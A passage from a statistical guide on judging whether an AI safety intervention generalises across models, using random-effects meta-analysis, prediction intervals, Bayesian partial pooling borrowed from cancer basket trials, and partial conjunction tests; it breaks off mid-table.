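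I² expresses heterogeneity as a share of the total variation:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

For the six models, I² is 69 per cent. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* stresses that I² is only a proportion, although readers often take it for a measure of how widely effects vary. If the developer used four times as many questions and measured the same six effects, I² would rise to 92 per cent because there would be less noise. The standard deviation τ is in percentage points and is easier to use.

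### An interval for the average over models

The oldest common method for a random-effects average, named after DerSimonian and Laird, puts 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average. It treats τ² as known, but Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015) point out in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* that this is far from true with few studies. In the six-model example, a 95 per cent interval for τ runs from 1.3 to 10.8 points, so the true effects could be fairly similar or very different.

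The Hartung-Knapp method allows for this uncertainty. It estimates the standard error of the average from the observed spread of the effects and uses the wider t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom:

average ± t(k − 1) × √( Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − average)² / ((k − 1) Σ wᵢ) )

where wᵢ is the random-effects weight. With equal weights the square root is just the standard deviation of the effects divided by √k. For the six models that is 4.51/√6, or 1.84 points, and t is 2.57, so the interval runs from 0.01 to 9.49. The older method gives 1.1 to 8.4. Both exclude zero, but the Hartung-Knapp interval does so by a hair.

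IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, compared the two methods on simulated trials of a treatment with no average effect. With five equally large trials and real differences between them, the older method gave false positives in 5.7 to 12.7 per cent of cases, depending on the size of those differences. The rate for Hartung-Knapp was 4.7 to 5.5 per cent. It rose to as much as 9.9 per cent when one trial was ten times as large as the rest, but a developer who gives every model the same questions avoids that problem.

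They also reanalysed 689 real meta-analyses from the Cochrane database of medical reviews. Of the 315 that were significant under the older method, a quarter were no longer significant under Hartung-Knapp. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* now recommends Hartung-Knapp as the main method. It warns that the older method is likely to mislead when, for example, there are fewer than ten studies, which matters here because few tests of a safety intervention include ten models.

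The Hartung-Knapp interval can be too narrow when results agree very closely. If the six effects had been 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 4.9 and 5.0, the interval would extend only 0.2 points either side of the average, even though each effect has a standard error of 2.5. Röver and colleagues examined a modified version that corrects this and is more conservative.

### Predicting the effect in a new model

The Hartung-Knapp interval concerns the average over all the models that might have been in the study. A developer about to release a seventh model wants to know what the intervention will do in that one. The usual 95 per cent prediction interval, which *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* sets out, is

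average ± t(k − 2) × √( τ² + SE² )

where SE is the standard error of the average. The τ² is there because the new model will have its own effect, which may lie well above or below the average. In the six-model example, t with four degrees of freedom is 2.78 and the square root is 4.19, so the interval runs from −6.9 to 16.4 points.

| Claim | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|
| Average over these six models | 2.75 to 6.75 |
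| Average over the population of models | 0.01 to 9.49 |
| Effect in one new model | −6.9 to 16.4 |

All three intervals come from the same six results. The second interval excludes zero, so the intervention would narrowly count as generalisable under the rule in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*. But the formula behind the third interval implies a 16 per cent chance that the intervention would make the next model less safe. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* recommends reporting the interval with a figure like this, the share of comparable studies expected to show a relevant benefit or harm.

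Testing more models narrows the first two intervals towards a single point, but not the third, the prediction interval. If the developer tested hundreds of models and still found an average of 4.75 and a τ of 3.8, the prediction interval would run from −2.6 to 12.1. To predict more precisely, the developer would have to find out why the models differ.

With only six models, the width of the interval is debatable. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls the use of k − 2 degrees of freedom an ad hoc choice, and some software uses the normal distribution instead, which gives an interval of −3.5 to 13.0 here. Mátrai and colleagues found that the usual formula covers less than 95 per cent on average when there are few studies. A version that simulates the uncertainty in τ² performed properly with as few as three studies, and *Frequentist prediction intervals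 for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) builds on that approach.

Mátrai and colleagues add that the 95 per cent coverage is an average over many hypothetical meta-analyses. With few studies, most intervals cover nearly all the true effects, but a minority cover far fewer. A developer with one interval can't tell which kind it is, so they can't assume that the intervention's true effect will fall inside it for 95 of the next 100 models.

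### The same calculation on the real results

Gringras published an effect for each model, so we can repeat the six-model calculation on his data. Each model's standard error is about 0.9 to 1.3 points by the formula for two separate sets of answers. This is probably a little high because the formula ignores the pairing of questions, but the models differ enough that any overestimate hardly matters.

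| Set-up | Pooled effect (95% interval, resampling questions) | Average over models (Hartung-Knapp interval) | τ | I² | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | −0.8 (−2.9 to 1.4) | 1.7 | 65% | −6 to 4 |
| Critic | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | −0.8 (−3.9 to 2.3) | 2.7 | 81% | −9 to 7 |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | −7.0 (−14.6 to 0.6) | 7.1 | 97% | −28 to 14 |

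For map-reduce, the interval becomes about nine times as wide and includes zero (p = 0.06). The older DerSimonian-Laird method would have given a significant result, with an interval of roughly −13 to −1. Map-reduce still harmed four of the six models, which each lost at least 6 points, far more than chance would produce. The other two did not get worse at all, so it remains uncertain how models in general respond.

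The equivalence findings do not carry over to models in general either. With models as the sample, the 90 per cent interval is −2.4 to 0.9 points for ReAct and −3.2 to 1.6 for the critic. Both extend beyond the 2-point margin. The critic is close to harmless on average in these six models on this mix of benchmarks, but the prediction interval for a seventh model includes a loss of 9 points.

ReAct also shows why I² should be reported with τ. Its I² of 65 per cent is close to the 69 per cent in the six-model example, but its true effects vary less than half as much, with a τ of 1.7 points compared with 3.8.

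### Safety leads in teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested interventions closer to what a safety team might adopt. Earlier research had found that a team of AI agents can behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model. Each team in the 2026 study had one project manager and eight programmers. The study tested several ways of organising these teams, usually with about 30 runs for each combination of model and method.

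One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, with safety scored as the share of sepsis cases it caught. The other was to write a news recommender, with safety scored on how little misinformation it recommended. In both, the stated safety goal conflicted with a business goal, so the agents had to trade one off against the other.

One of the interventions was a safety lead, one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system. Another added a written safety specification to the safety lead. The table gives the gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in points. Calculating the last row requires no standard errors, because with equal weights the Hartung-Knapp interval depends only on the effects.

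| Model | Sepsis: lead | Sepsis: lead and document | News: lead | News: lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 78.9 | 84.2 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 7.0 | 15.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 37.6 | 36.1 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9 | 19.1 | −0.2 | 11.7 |
| Opus 4.1 | −0.6 | 10.9 | −5.6 | 10.4 |
| Average | 31.0 | 35.9 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| 95% interval for the average over models | −6.4 to 68.4 | 0.3 to 71.5 | −4.2 to 9.4 | 2.7 to 15.3 |

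The combination improved all five models on both tasks, which supports the paper's conclusion that it is the most reliable option. The lead alone had uneven results. In a pooled analysis of the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues estimated its gain at 26 points (p < 0.01). They grouped the runs by model and type of team to calculate standard errors, but if the five models are treated as the sample, the interval for the gain includes zero.

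The second column shows a weakness of the method. Every model gained at least 10 points, yet the interval almost reaches zero. If Mythos Preview had gained 30 points instead of 84, the average would be lower but the interval would be 12.6 to 37.4, which looks like much stronger evidence. One exceptionally good result increases the estimated spread more than the average, and the method assumes a normal distribution, in which results equally far below the average are just as likely. Five models are too few to check that assumption, so a table of individual effects should accompany the interval.

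Much of the spread arises because some models lose more safety than others when they work in a team. On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview scored about 59 points lower in a team than as a single agent, while Sonnet 4.6 scored only about 1 point lower, so an intervention that restores lost safety has little to restore in Sonnet. The gains from the combination have a standard deviation of 29 points, but if the team's score is compared with that of a single agent on the same model, the standard deviation is 13. A developer who finds high heterogeneity should check whether it comes from the choice of scale before concluding that the intervention is unpredictable.

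### What the models are a sample of

A prediction interval assumes that the tested models and the next one come from the same population. More exactly, *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (2025) requires them to be exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data nobody has reason to expect a larger effect in one than in another. If each model's effect is instead a separate fixed quantity, the effects in the tested models give no basis for predicting the effect in an untested one.

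The developer has to say which population that is. Gringras chose one flagship chat model from each of six developers and left out small models, specialised reasoning models and models adapted to one field. His results could reasonably represent flagship chat models of early 2026. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's Claude models, which they list as a limitation. Their intervals apply at best to the next Claude model, and may be too narrow even for that, because related models provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

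The next model is also newer than the tested ones. On the sepsis task, the loss from working in a team was largest in the most capable model and small in the two least capable. If that trend continues, an interval centred on the average of past models will be in the wrong place. But on the news task, the most capable model had the smallest loss, about 3 points compared with 12 to 17 in the others. A developer can add capability to the analysis as an explanatory variable (meta-regression), but five models are too few to tell a trend from a coincidence.

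The right unit to sample may be a model together with its agent framework, the software that supplies its tools and workflow, rather than the model alone. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each of 126 combinations of language model and framework as a separate study of how an agent's behaviour relates to success in fixing software faults. In 47 combinations, agents succeeded more often when they made fewer errors along the way, and in 48 they succeeded more often when they made more. The framework explained 64 per cent of the variation between combinations in how the length of a run related to success, and the language model explained 10 per cent. The combinations overlap heavily, since 33 of them share one framework, so they are not 126 independent studies. Even so, testing an intervention on six models inside a single framework cannot show whether its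 effect changes with the framework.

The population average also differs from the average effect on users, because some models have many more users than others. The typical effect on the benchmarks would be close to −15 points if most users of map-reduce ran Opus, and close to zero if most ran Llama.

### When the weak results go unpublished

Gringras tested all six models himself and reported the results for all of them. A meta-analysis of separate papers, each testing the intervention on a different model, includes only the results that someone chose to publish.

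Suppose six teams had each tested one model in the six-model example, and only those with a significant gain wrote a paper. The results for models A, B, C and D would be published, and the failures, E and F, would not. The average would rise from 4.75 to 7.4 points. Leaving out E and F would also remove the evidence that models differ. Q would fall to 1.8, below the 3 expected by chance, so the estimates of I² and τ² would both be zero. The prediction interval would run from 2.0 to 12.8 points, and a reader would conclude that the intervention is almost certain to help the next model.

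The bias is worst when effects are small. If an intervention truly adds 2 points in every model and each team has a standard error of 2.5, about one team in eight will find a significant gain, and those published gains will average 6.1 points. If the intervention does nothing, the published gains will still average 5.8. More papers of the same kind would make the average more precise but no closer to the true effect.

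The same thing happens inside a single study if a developer tests twelve models and reports only the six that responded. A pre-registered list of models makes the omission visible. For separate papers, the closest substitute is to include only studies that registered their models in advance and ask the teams for any unpublished results.

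## One cancer drug in several tumour types: partial pooling

A random-effects average describes models in general, but an operator who runs model F wants an estimate for that model. Model F's own result is noisy, and the average over all six models ignores whatever sets F apart. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates the effect for each model partly from its own data and partly from the other models' data. Cancer researchers have studied the method closely because they often have only a handful of patients with each type of tumour.

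Researchers use partial pooling in basket trials, which test one drug on several tumour types, usually ones that share a genetic mutation. Each tumour type is a "basket". A developer who tries one intervention on six models, with a few training runs each, has data with the same structure. One difference is that most basket trials have no control group, so researchers compare the share of patients who respond to the drug against a fixed reference rate.

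*Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* (Zhou and Ji, 2024) reports a trial of the drug imatinib in ten subtypes of sarcoma, a cancer of bone and soft tissue. Of 179 patients, 28 (15.6 per cent) responded. The last column below gives partially pooled response rates, assuming that the true rates have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points across subtypes. This has the same effect as adding to each subtype 20 imaginary patients who respond at the average rate.

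| Subtype | Responded | Separate estimate (%) | Partially pooled estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angiosarcoma | 2 of 15 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| Ewing sarcoma | 0 of 13 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| Fibrosarcoma | 1 of 12 | 8.3 | 12.9 |
| Leiomyosarcoma | 6 of 28 | 21.4 | 19.0 |
| Liposarcoma | 7 of 29 | 24.1 | 20.7 |
| Malignant fibrous histiocytoma | 3 of 29 | 10.3 | 12.5 |
| Osteosarcoma | 5 of 26 | 19.2 | 17.7 |
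| Nerve sheath tumour | 1 of 5 | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| Rhabdomyosarcoma | 0 of 2 | 0.0 | 14.2 |
| Synovial sarcoma | 3 of 20 | 15.0 | 15.3 |

None of the 13 patients with Ewing sarcoma or the two with rhabdomyosarcoma responded, but the pooled estimates for the two subtypes differ because 13 failures are much stronger evidence than two. Using a reference response rate of 30 per cent, the investigators concluded that imatinib was not active in either sarcoma. For rhabdomyosarcoma, that conclusion depends almost entirely on data from the other subtypes, because two patients without a response are compatible with a true rate as high as 84 per cent.

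Some trials pool completely and report one response rate for all patients. Larotrectinib, a drug for tumours with a particular gene fusion, produced a response in 75 per cent of 55 patients with 12 types of cancer, and regulators approved it for tumours with that fusion anywhere in the body. Zhou and Ji consider this a special case, because the fusion directly causes the cancers that carry it. Complete pooling is also common where the case for it is weaker. In *Basket trials in oncology*, Kasim, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 146 basket trials and found that few used partial pooling. Eight of the 32 completed trials reported only the pooled response rate, so readers could not tell whether the drug had failed in any one tumour type.

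### Weighting a model's own result

The usual form of partial pooling is the normal hierarchical model, which makes the same two assumptions as a random-effects meta-analysis. With θᵢ as the true effect in model i, they are

yᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, σᵢ²)

θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

There are then two pieces of information about θᵢ. One is the model's own result, with variance σᵢ², and the other is the average over models, from which a single model typically differs with variance τ². Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives

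estimate for model i = wᵢyᵢ + (1 − wᵢ)μ

wᵢ = τ² / (τ² + σᵢ²)

If the models differ a lot or a model's result is precise, wᵢ is close to 1 and the model's estimate hardly moves. If the models are nearly alike or the result is noisy, the estimate moves most of the way to the average. Statisticians call this movement shrinkage.

In the six-model example, the average is 4.75 points, τ² is about 14.1 and σ² is 6.25. The weight on each model's own result is therefore 14.1/20.4, or 0.69. The estimate for model F is 0.69 × (−2.5) + 0.31 × 4.75, which is −0.3 points. The table also shows what happens if the developer assumes a much smaller or larger τ.

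| Model | Measured effect | Estimate with τ = 1 | Estimate with τ = 3.8 | Estimate with τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5.5 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| B | 7.5 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| C | 6.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| D | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| E | 1.5 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| F | −2.5 | 3.75 | −0.3 | −2.1 |

With τ at 3.8, partial pooling reduces the uncertainty about each effect from 2.5 to about 2.2 points, as much as asking a third more questions would. Luck tends to inflate the largest result in a set, and pooling counteracts this by lowering A's estimate from 10 to 8.4. If the assumptions hold, the pooled estimates are closer to the true effects on average, but a particular estimate can still be worse, especially for a model that really is unlike the rest.

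### The assumed spread can turn harm into benefit

The intervention worsened F's measured safety score by 2.5 points, but with τ at 1, partial pooling gives an estimated gain of 3.75 points for F, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.1 to 6.4. A developer who published only this estimate would be telling operators of F that the intervention almost certainly helps them.

Six results are too few to rule out such a mistake. The 95 per cent interval for τ in this example runs from 1.3 to 10.8, and over that range the estimate for F goes from a gain of 3.2 points to a loss of 2.1. That estimate changes sign when τ is about 3.4, close to the best estimate of τ, 3.8.

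A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each value of τ before the data, and uses the results to update it to a posterior distribution. The final estimate for F averages over this posterior instead of relying on a single value of τ. With only six models, the prior still matters a great deal. A common choice is the half-normal distribution, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. The estimate for F is −0.3 if the half-normal's scale is 10 points and about +3.2 if it is 1 point.

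Zhou and Ji describe the same difficulty in basket trials, which usually include too few tumour types to estimate the spread accurately. If the analyst underestimates it, the method borrows too much across tumour types and false claims become more common. They also warn that a prior can look vague when it isn't. Researchers long used an inverse-gamma distribution with very small parameters for the variance, until the statistician Andrew Gelman showed that it could push the estimated spread towards zero. He recommended a family of priors that includes the half-normal, with a large scale.

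### Which models can share information

Partial pooling, like a prediction interval, treats the models as exchangeable. This means their true effects may be very different, as long as nobody could have predicted which would be larger.

This assumption may not hold when the groups are already known to differ in a way that matters. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, gives the example of a cancer drug that targets a certain molecule. Patients whose tumours have the molecule should benefit more than those whose tumours lack it, so the two groups are not exchangeable. Likewise, a developer who tests a prompt about checking one's reasoning should not pool models that reason in steps with models that answer immediately. Zhou and Ji suggest either pooling only within groups that are expected to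 be similar, or including the known difference as an explanatory variable and pooling the variation that remains.

Zhou and Ji note that a tumour type with a low response rate to standard treatment will often have a low response rate to the new drug, so it may make more sense to pool improvements over the reference rate than the rates themselves. They measure these improvements in log-odds, where the log-odds of a rate p is log(p/(1 − p)).

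The safety paragraph in *Mind the GAP* shows why this choice can matter. Pooling its effects in percentage points, with the cautious standard errors for 84 answers, would raise the estimate for Claude from 15 to about 18, towards the average of 28. But Claude was already safe in 80 per cent of cases, so it could not have gained more than 20 points. In log-odds, Claude's gain was 1.56, the third largest of the six models and close to GPT-5.2's 1.79, so it is no longer unusually low and doesn't need to be pulled upwards.

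### A tumour type that did not respond

A trial of vemurafenib, a drug for cancers with a mutation called BRAF V600, included a group of ten patients with colorectal cancer, none of whom responded. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues reanalysed the trial with several methods in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (2023). Zhou and Ji list these ten patients as also having taken a second drug, but the discrepancy doesn't affect how pooling works.

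| Disease | Patients | Separate estimate (%) | Hierarchical model (%) | Mixture model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-small-cell lung cancer | 20 | 39.9 | 36.2 | 38.4 |
| Colorectal cancer | 10 | 0.9 | 9.7 | 5.9 |
| Bile duct cancer | 8 | 12.6 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| Two rare histiocyte disorders | 18 | 33.3 | 30.9 | 32.6 |
| Thyroid cancer | 7 | 28.5 | 26.7 | 28.8 |

The hierarchical model raised the estimate for colorectal cancer from almost zero to 9.7 per cent. The calculated chance that the true rate exceeded 15 per cent, the level the trial treated as inactive, rose from 0.8 to 26 per cent. A 26 per cent chance would not have been enough to declare the drug effective, but it might have persuaded someone to enrol more patients. In thyroid cancer, pooling reduced the uncertainty from 16 to 13 percentage points, as intended.

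One real trial can't show how often pooling misleads, because nobody knows the true response rates. Zhou and Ji simulated 1,000 trials for each scenario, each trial with four groups of 20 patients. The drug either left the response rate at the reference level of 20 per cent or raised it to 35 per cent. They compared separate analysis with moderate and strong borrowing, which used half-normal priors for the spread between groups, with scales of 3 for moderate and 0.3 for strong in log-odds. They set the thresholds for claiming that the drug worked so that, if it worked in no group, the chance of any false claim was 5 per cent.

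| Result | No borrowing | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works in all four groups: chance of detecting it in any given group | 26% | 54% | 79% |
| Drug works in all four groups: chance of detecting it in all of them | 0.2% | 19% | 64% |
| Drug works in three groups: chance of a false claim in the fourth | 1% | 9% | 34% |
| Drug works in one group: chance of detecting it there | 27% | 27% | 25% |

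When the groups are alike, strong borrowing triples the power. But when the drug works in three groups and fails in the fourth, strong borrowing leads to a false claim that it works in the fourth about a third of the time, because the three successes raise the estimate for that group.

The analyst can prevent this by raising the threshold until the chance of any false claim is at most 5 per cent in every scenario tested. This removes most of the extra power. If the drug works in all four groups, the chance of detecting it in a given group becomes 40 per cent with moderate borrowing and 36 per cent with strong borrowing. If it works in only one group, the chance of detecting it there falls from 27 per cent without borrowing to 17 per cent with moderate borrowing and 4 per cent with strong borrowing.

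Zhou and Ji still favour careful borrowing. They argue that an analyst who chooses to pool believes the groups are probably similar, so a method's performance when they are similar should count for more. This is reasonable for deciding which tumour types deserve a larger trial, since that trial can catch a false positive. The argument is weaker for a safety intervention that operators will switch on immediately, because they most need to know about a model in which it fails, even if such a model is unlikely.

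### Letting a model leave the pool

Several methods try to borrow information only between similar groups. In one of them, the exchangeability-nonexchangeability (EXNEX) model, each group's effect comes either from the shared distribution or from a separate prior. Analysts usually start with a probability of one half for each possibility, then update it with the data. The "mixture model" column in the vemurafenib table uses this method.

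Daniells and colleagues simulated trials with five groups of 13 patients. They set each method so that, if the drug worked in no group, it would falsely claim a benefit in any given group in 10 per cent of trials. When the drug worked in only one group, the false claim rate in the other four was 16.9 per cent with the hierarchical model and 11.8 per cent with EXNEX. When the drug worked in two to four groups, the hierarchical model's rate ranged from 21.6 to 42.1 per cent. EXNEX's rate reached 16.1 per cent when the drug failed in only one group. EXNEX also kept much of the benefit of pooling, with 92.2 per cent power when the drug worked in all five groups, compared with 88.0 per cent for separate analysis.

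These scenarios were chosen by hand, so Daniells and colleagues also drew the true response rates at random for each of 20,000 simulated trials. EXNEX gave the right conclusion about all five groups in 64 per cent of trials, compared with 63 per cent for the hierarchical model and 58 per cent for separate analysis. The rate of false claims was 5.0 per cent with the hierarchical model and 3.2 per cent with EXNEX.

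The mixture is not very good at identifying a group that differs from the rest. In the vemurafenib trial, the probability that colorectal cancer belonged to the shared distribution stayed at 0.50, while it fell to between 0.36 and 0.42 for the other four diseases. Daniells and colleagues proposed a modified version that first removes any group whose response rate is too far from every other group's. It removed colorectal cancer, but the estimate for it was still 6.1 per cent. That estimate still depended on the separate prior for groups outside the pool, which was centred on a response rate of 35 per cent, and ten patients were too few to outweigh it completely.

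The modified version with the strictest cut-off kept the rate of false claims between 10 and 11.2 per cent when the groups were the same size. With unequal groups, it rarely borrowed information between them because it required two observed response rates to be identical. Developers who give every model the same number of questions and runs would avoid that problem.

### Adding a newly released model

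Basket trials sometimes add a tumour type partway through, much as a developer may add a model released after the first tests. The new group has the least data, so its estimate relies most heavily on data from the others. Suppose a seventh model joins the six-model example, and a small test shows a loss of 5 points with a standard error of 5. If the average and τ come from the first six models, the new model's own result gets a weight of 0.36, and its estimated effect is a gain of 1.2 points.

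Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2025), in *How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing*, simulated a trial with four groups of 24 patients and a new group of 14 added later. They used EXNEX and aimed for a 10 per cent false claim rate in each group. When the drug worked in the first four groups but not the new one, the false claim rate in the new group was almost 30 per cent. They had set the thresholds in the usual way, by assuming that the drug worked in none of the groups. When they instead set them so that the rate averaged 10 per cent over several scenarios, including some in which the drug worked in only some groups, the new group's rate fell to about 13 per cent.

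The gain from borrowing depended on whether the drug worked in the older groups. When the new group was analysed alone, the chance of detecting a real effect in it was 65 per cent. Borrowing raised that chance when the drug worked in all the older groups, but lowered it to 54 per cent when the drug worked in none of them. In one of the designs, the new group's estimate used data from the older groups, but their estimates did not use data from the new group. The advantage for a developer is that a new release cannot change published estimates for older models.

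The existing model most similar to a new one is often its predecessor. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2025) combined borrowing within a trial with borrowing from earlier trials of the same drug in *Incorporating historic information to further improve power when conducting Bayesian information borrowing*. One of their methods uses a power prior, which counts each earlier patient as a fraction of a current one. If a successor to F showed a gain of 5 points, with a standard error of 2.5, and the developer counted F's result at half weight, the combined estimate would be 2.5 points. In their simulations, adding a power prior to EXNEX increased power while keeping error rates similar. The fraction still needs a justification, and being the next version from the same developer is a weak one if the company has changed its safety training.

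### Whether pooling replaces a correction for multiple tests

Gelman, Hill and Yajima argued in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012) that hierarchical models make corrections such as Bonferroni's unnecessary. A classical correction widens the intervals without changing the estimates. Partial pooling moves the estimates towards one another, so an extreme result that is due to chance becomes less extreme and fewer differences between groups look convincing.

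Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, brought this approach to AI testing. Their *HiBayES* is both a guide and a software package for hierarchical Bayesian analysis of test results. They state that the analysis needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons, because a single statistical model estimates all the quantities at once.

The argument is strongest when the intervention has no effect on any model. If the developer pools completely, there is one estimate and a 5 per cent chance of a false claim, compared with 26 per cent for six separate tests. With partial pooling, the chance is between these two figures and depends on τ.

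But shrinkage moves results towards the average over models, which may be far from zero. Suppose an intervention adds 7 points in five models and does nothing in the sixth, with a standard error of 2.5 in each. Separate tests detect each real effect 80 per cent of the time and wrongly report a gain in the sixth model 2.5 per cent of the time. Partial pooling with τ at 3.8 raises the detection rate to about 90 per cent, but it also raises the rate of false gains in the sixth model to about 10 per cent. With τ at 1, the false gain appears almost every time. A Bonferroni or Holm correction would instead have made a false claim about the sixth model less likely than separate tests do.

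The same thing happens to model D in the six-model example. Holm's procedure doesn't support a claim about D, but D's partially pooled interval runs from 1.0 to 9.5 points, which excludes zero. That may be the better conclusion, since D's result agrees well with those of A, B and C. But it depends on the assumption that the models are exchangeable, and someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept the conclusion.

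*HiBayES* does not report simulations of how often its conclusions would be wrong. Some of its example priors also assume quite small differences. In a comparison of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the spread between models has a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 points when half the answers are correct. The data sets there were large enough to keep the estimates close to the raw scores, but with the same prior for the spread of effects in the six-model example, F's estimate would become a gain of about 0.9 points.

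Luettgau and colleagues also suggest calling two models equivalent if the narrower of their two intervals lies inside the wider one. Noisy data can make models pass this test, because noise widens the intervals. For example, an effect measured at 5 points with a standard error of 1 has an interval of 3.0 to 7.0, and an effect measured at zero with a standard error of 5 has an interval of −9.8 to 9.8. The second interval contains the first, so the rule would call the two effects equivalent, whereas an equivalence test with a fixed margin would not.

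Hierarchical models are also useful without pooling different AI models. Luettgau and colleagues analysed 11,650 attempts by four language models at 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. Repeated attempts at a task mostly had the same result, and an analysis that gave each task its own success rate fitted the data much better than one that did not. The same approach would handle the nine answers per prompt in *Mind the GAP*.

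### What the US drug regulator proposes

The FDA draft guidance appeared in January 2026 and is not binding. It covers Bayesian analyses that serve as the main evidence for a drug's safety and effectiveness, and it allows borrowing of data between related diseases, between patient subgroups and from earlier trials. A company must explain why the borrowed data are relevant and why a trial without borrowing would not be feasible. It must also search for all the relevant evidence, including unfavourable results, and specify the prior before the trial.

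In its guidance, the regulator pays particular attention to the risk that borrowed data will overwhelm new data. If a company tests a drug in children and uses the results from adults at full weight, the adult results alone may meet the criterion for success, regardless of the children's results. Similarly, in the six-model example with τ at 1, the first six results imply a 99.9 per cent chance that the intervention helps an untested seventh model. The regulator therefore wants companies to discount borrowed data, and it notes the advantages of methods that borrow less when old and new results disagree. Companies should simulate such disagreements in advance, including the case where the drug has no effect in the new population.

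For a Bayesian trial, the criterion for success usually has the form

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the true effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and c is the required probability. With a at zero, c at 0.975 and τ at 3.8, models A to D would pass. If the developer required a gain of at least 2 points, only A and B would.

The guidance describes three ways to choose a and c. The first is to calibrate them so that the family-wise error rate stays at the conventional level, typically 2.5 per cent in the direction of benefit. This suits trials that use Bayesian methods to handle a complicated design, without borrowing information. The second is to interpret the posterior probability directly, so that a 98 per cent chance of benefit means a 2 per cent chance of none. This is credible only if the prior accurately summarises what was known. The third is to take account of the drug's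 risks and the consequences of a wrong decision.

If the company and the regulator agree not to calibrate the trial to the error rate, the company still has to show how the trial would perform. It can simulate many trials and report how often a positive conclusion would be correct and the average error of the estimates. The simulated drug effects should come from several plausible distributions, including pessimistic ones, and these distributions need not match the prior used in the final analysis. For a safety intervention, a pessimistic simulation would include some models that the intervention harms.

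The guidance agrees with part of the case against corrections. It advises against using the false claim rate to measure how much a trial borrows, because that rate is calculated assuming no effect, while the prior assumes there is one. But it does not take a hierarchical model's reliability for granted, and it requires the final report to show the results under other reasonable priors, with different amounts of borrowing. For model F, those results would range from a clear gain to a loss of about 2 points, so operators could see that the test had not settled whether the intervention helps them.

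## One algorithm on many datasets: counting where it works

Partial pooling depends on an assumption about how much models differ, and in the six-model example that assumption determines whether model F appears to gain or lose. A count avoids this assumption because the developer claims only that the intervention works in at least a certain number of the tested models, however large or small the effects are. Dror and colleagues recommend such counts for algorithms tested on many datasets and work through several real comparisons.

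One comparison uses Amazon product reviews. An algorithm learns from reviews of one kind of product, such as books, and then judges whether reviews of another kind, such as kitchen appliances, are positive or negative. Four kinds of product give 12 pairings. A newer algorithm, AE-SCL-SR, scored higher than an established one, MSDA, in 11 of them, by up to 4.9 percentage points. Ten of those gains had p-values below 0.05, so most papers would have reported ten wins, but the method that Dror and colleagues recommend supports a claim of at least six.

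Six is a lower bound, so the other four wins may also be real, and the true number could be 12. The method guarantees that the bound exceeds the true number at most 5 per cent of the time, while the naive count has no such limit. When Dror and colleagues simulated 100 independent datasets on which two algorithms were equally good, the naive count gave at least one win in 96 per cent of 1,000 repeats, compared with 0.1 per cent for their method.

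### Testing "at least three of six"

The same method works with models in place of datasets. It uses the partial conjunction test, which the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller published in 2008. With N models, the null hypothesis is that the intervention works in fewer than u of them. A developer who rejects it may claim that the intervention works in at least u.

Jaljuli, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying replicability and consistency in systematic reviews*, explain the logic behind the test. Take the claim that an intervention works in at least three of six models. If the claim is true, at most three models fail to benefit, so any group of four must include one that does. If it is false, at least four models fail to benefit, and those four form a group with no success in it. The developer therefore has to show, for every possible group of four, that the intervention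 works in at least one member. The hardest group is the one with the four largest p-values. A Bonferroni correction for four tests multiplies the smallest p-value in that group by four, and if the result is below the threshold, every other group passes too. The general formula is

p(at least u of N) = (N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎

where p₍ᵤ₎ is the u-th smallest of the N p-values. The developer tries u = 1, then 2, and so on, and stops at the first failure.

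The p-values here should be one-sided, so that a measured loss doesn't count as evidence of a gain. For models A to E, they are half the two-sided values. For model F, which showed a loss, the one-sided p-value is 0.84. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives 2.5 per cent as the usual threshold for a one-sided test. The last column of the table gives a version for independent tests, explained below.

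| Claim | Model ranked u-th | One-sided p-value | Multiplier | p-value for the claim (Bonferroni) | p-value for the claim (Fisher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 | A | 0.00003 | 6 | 0.0002 | below 0.0001 |
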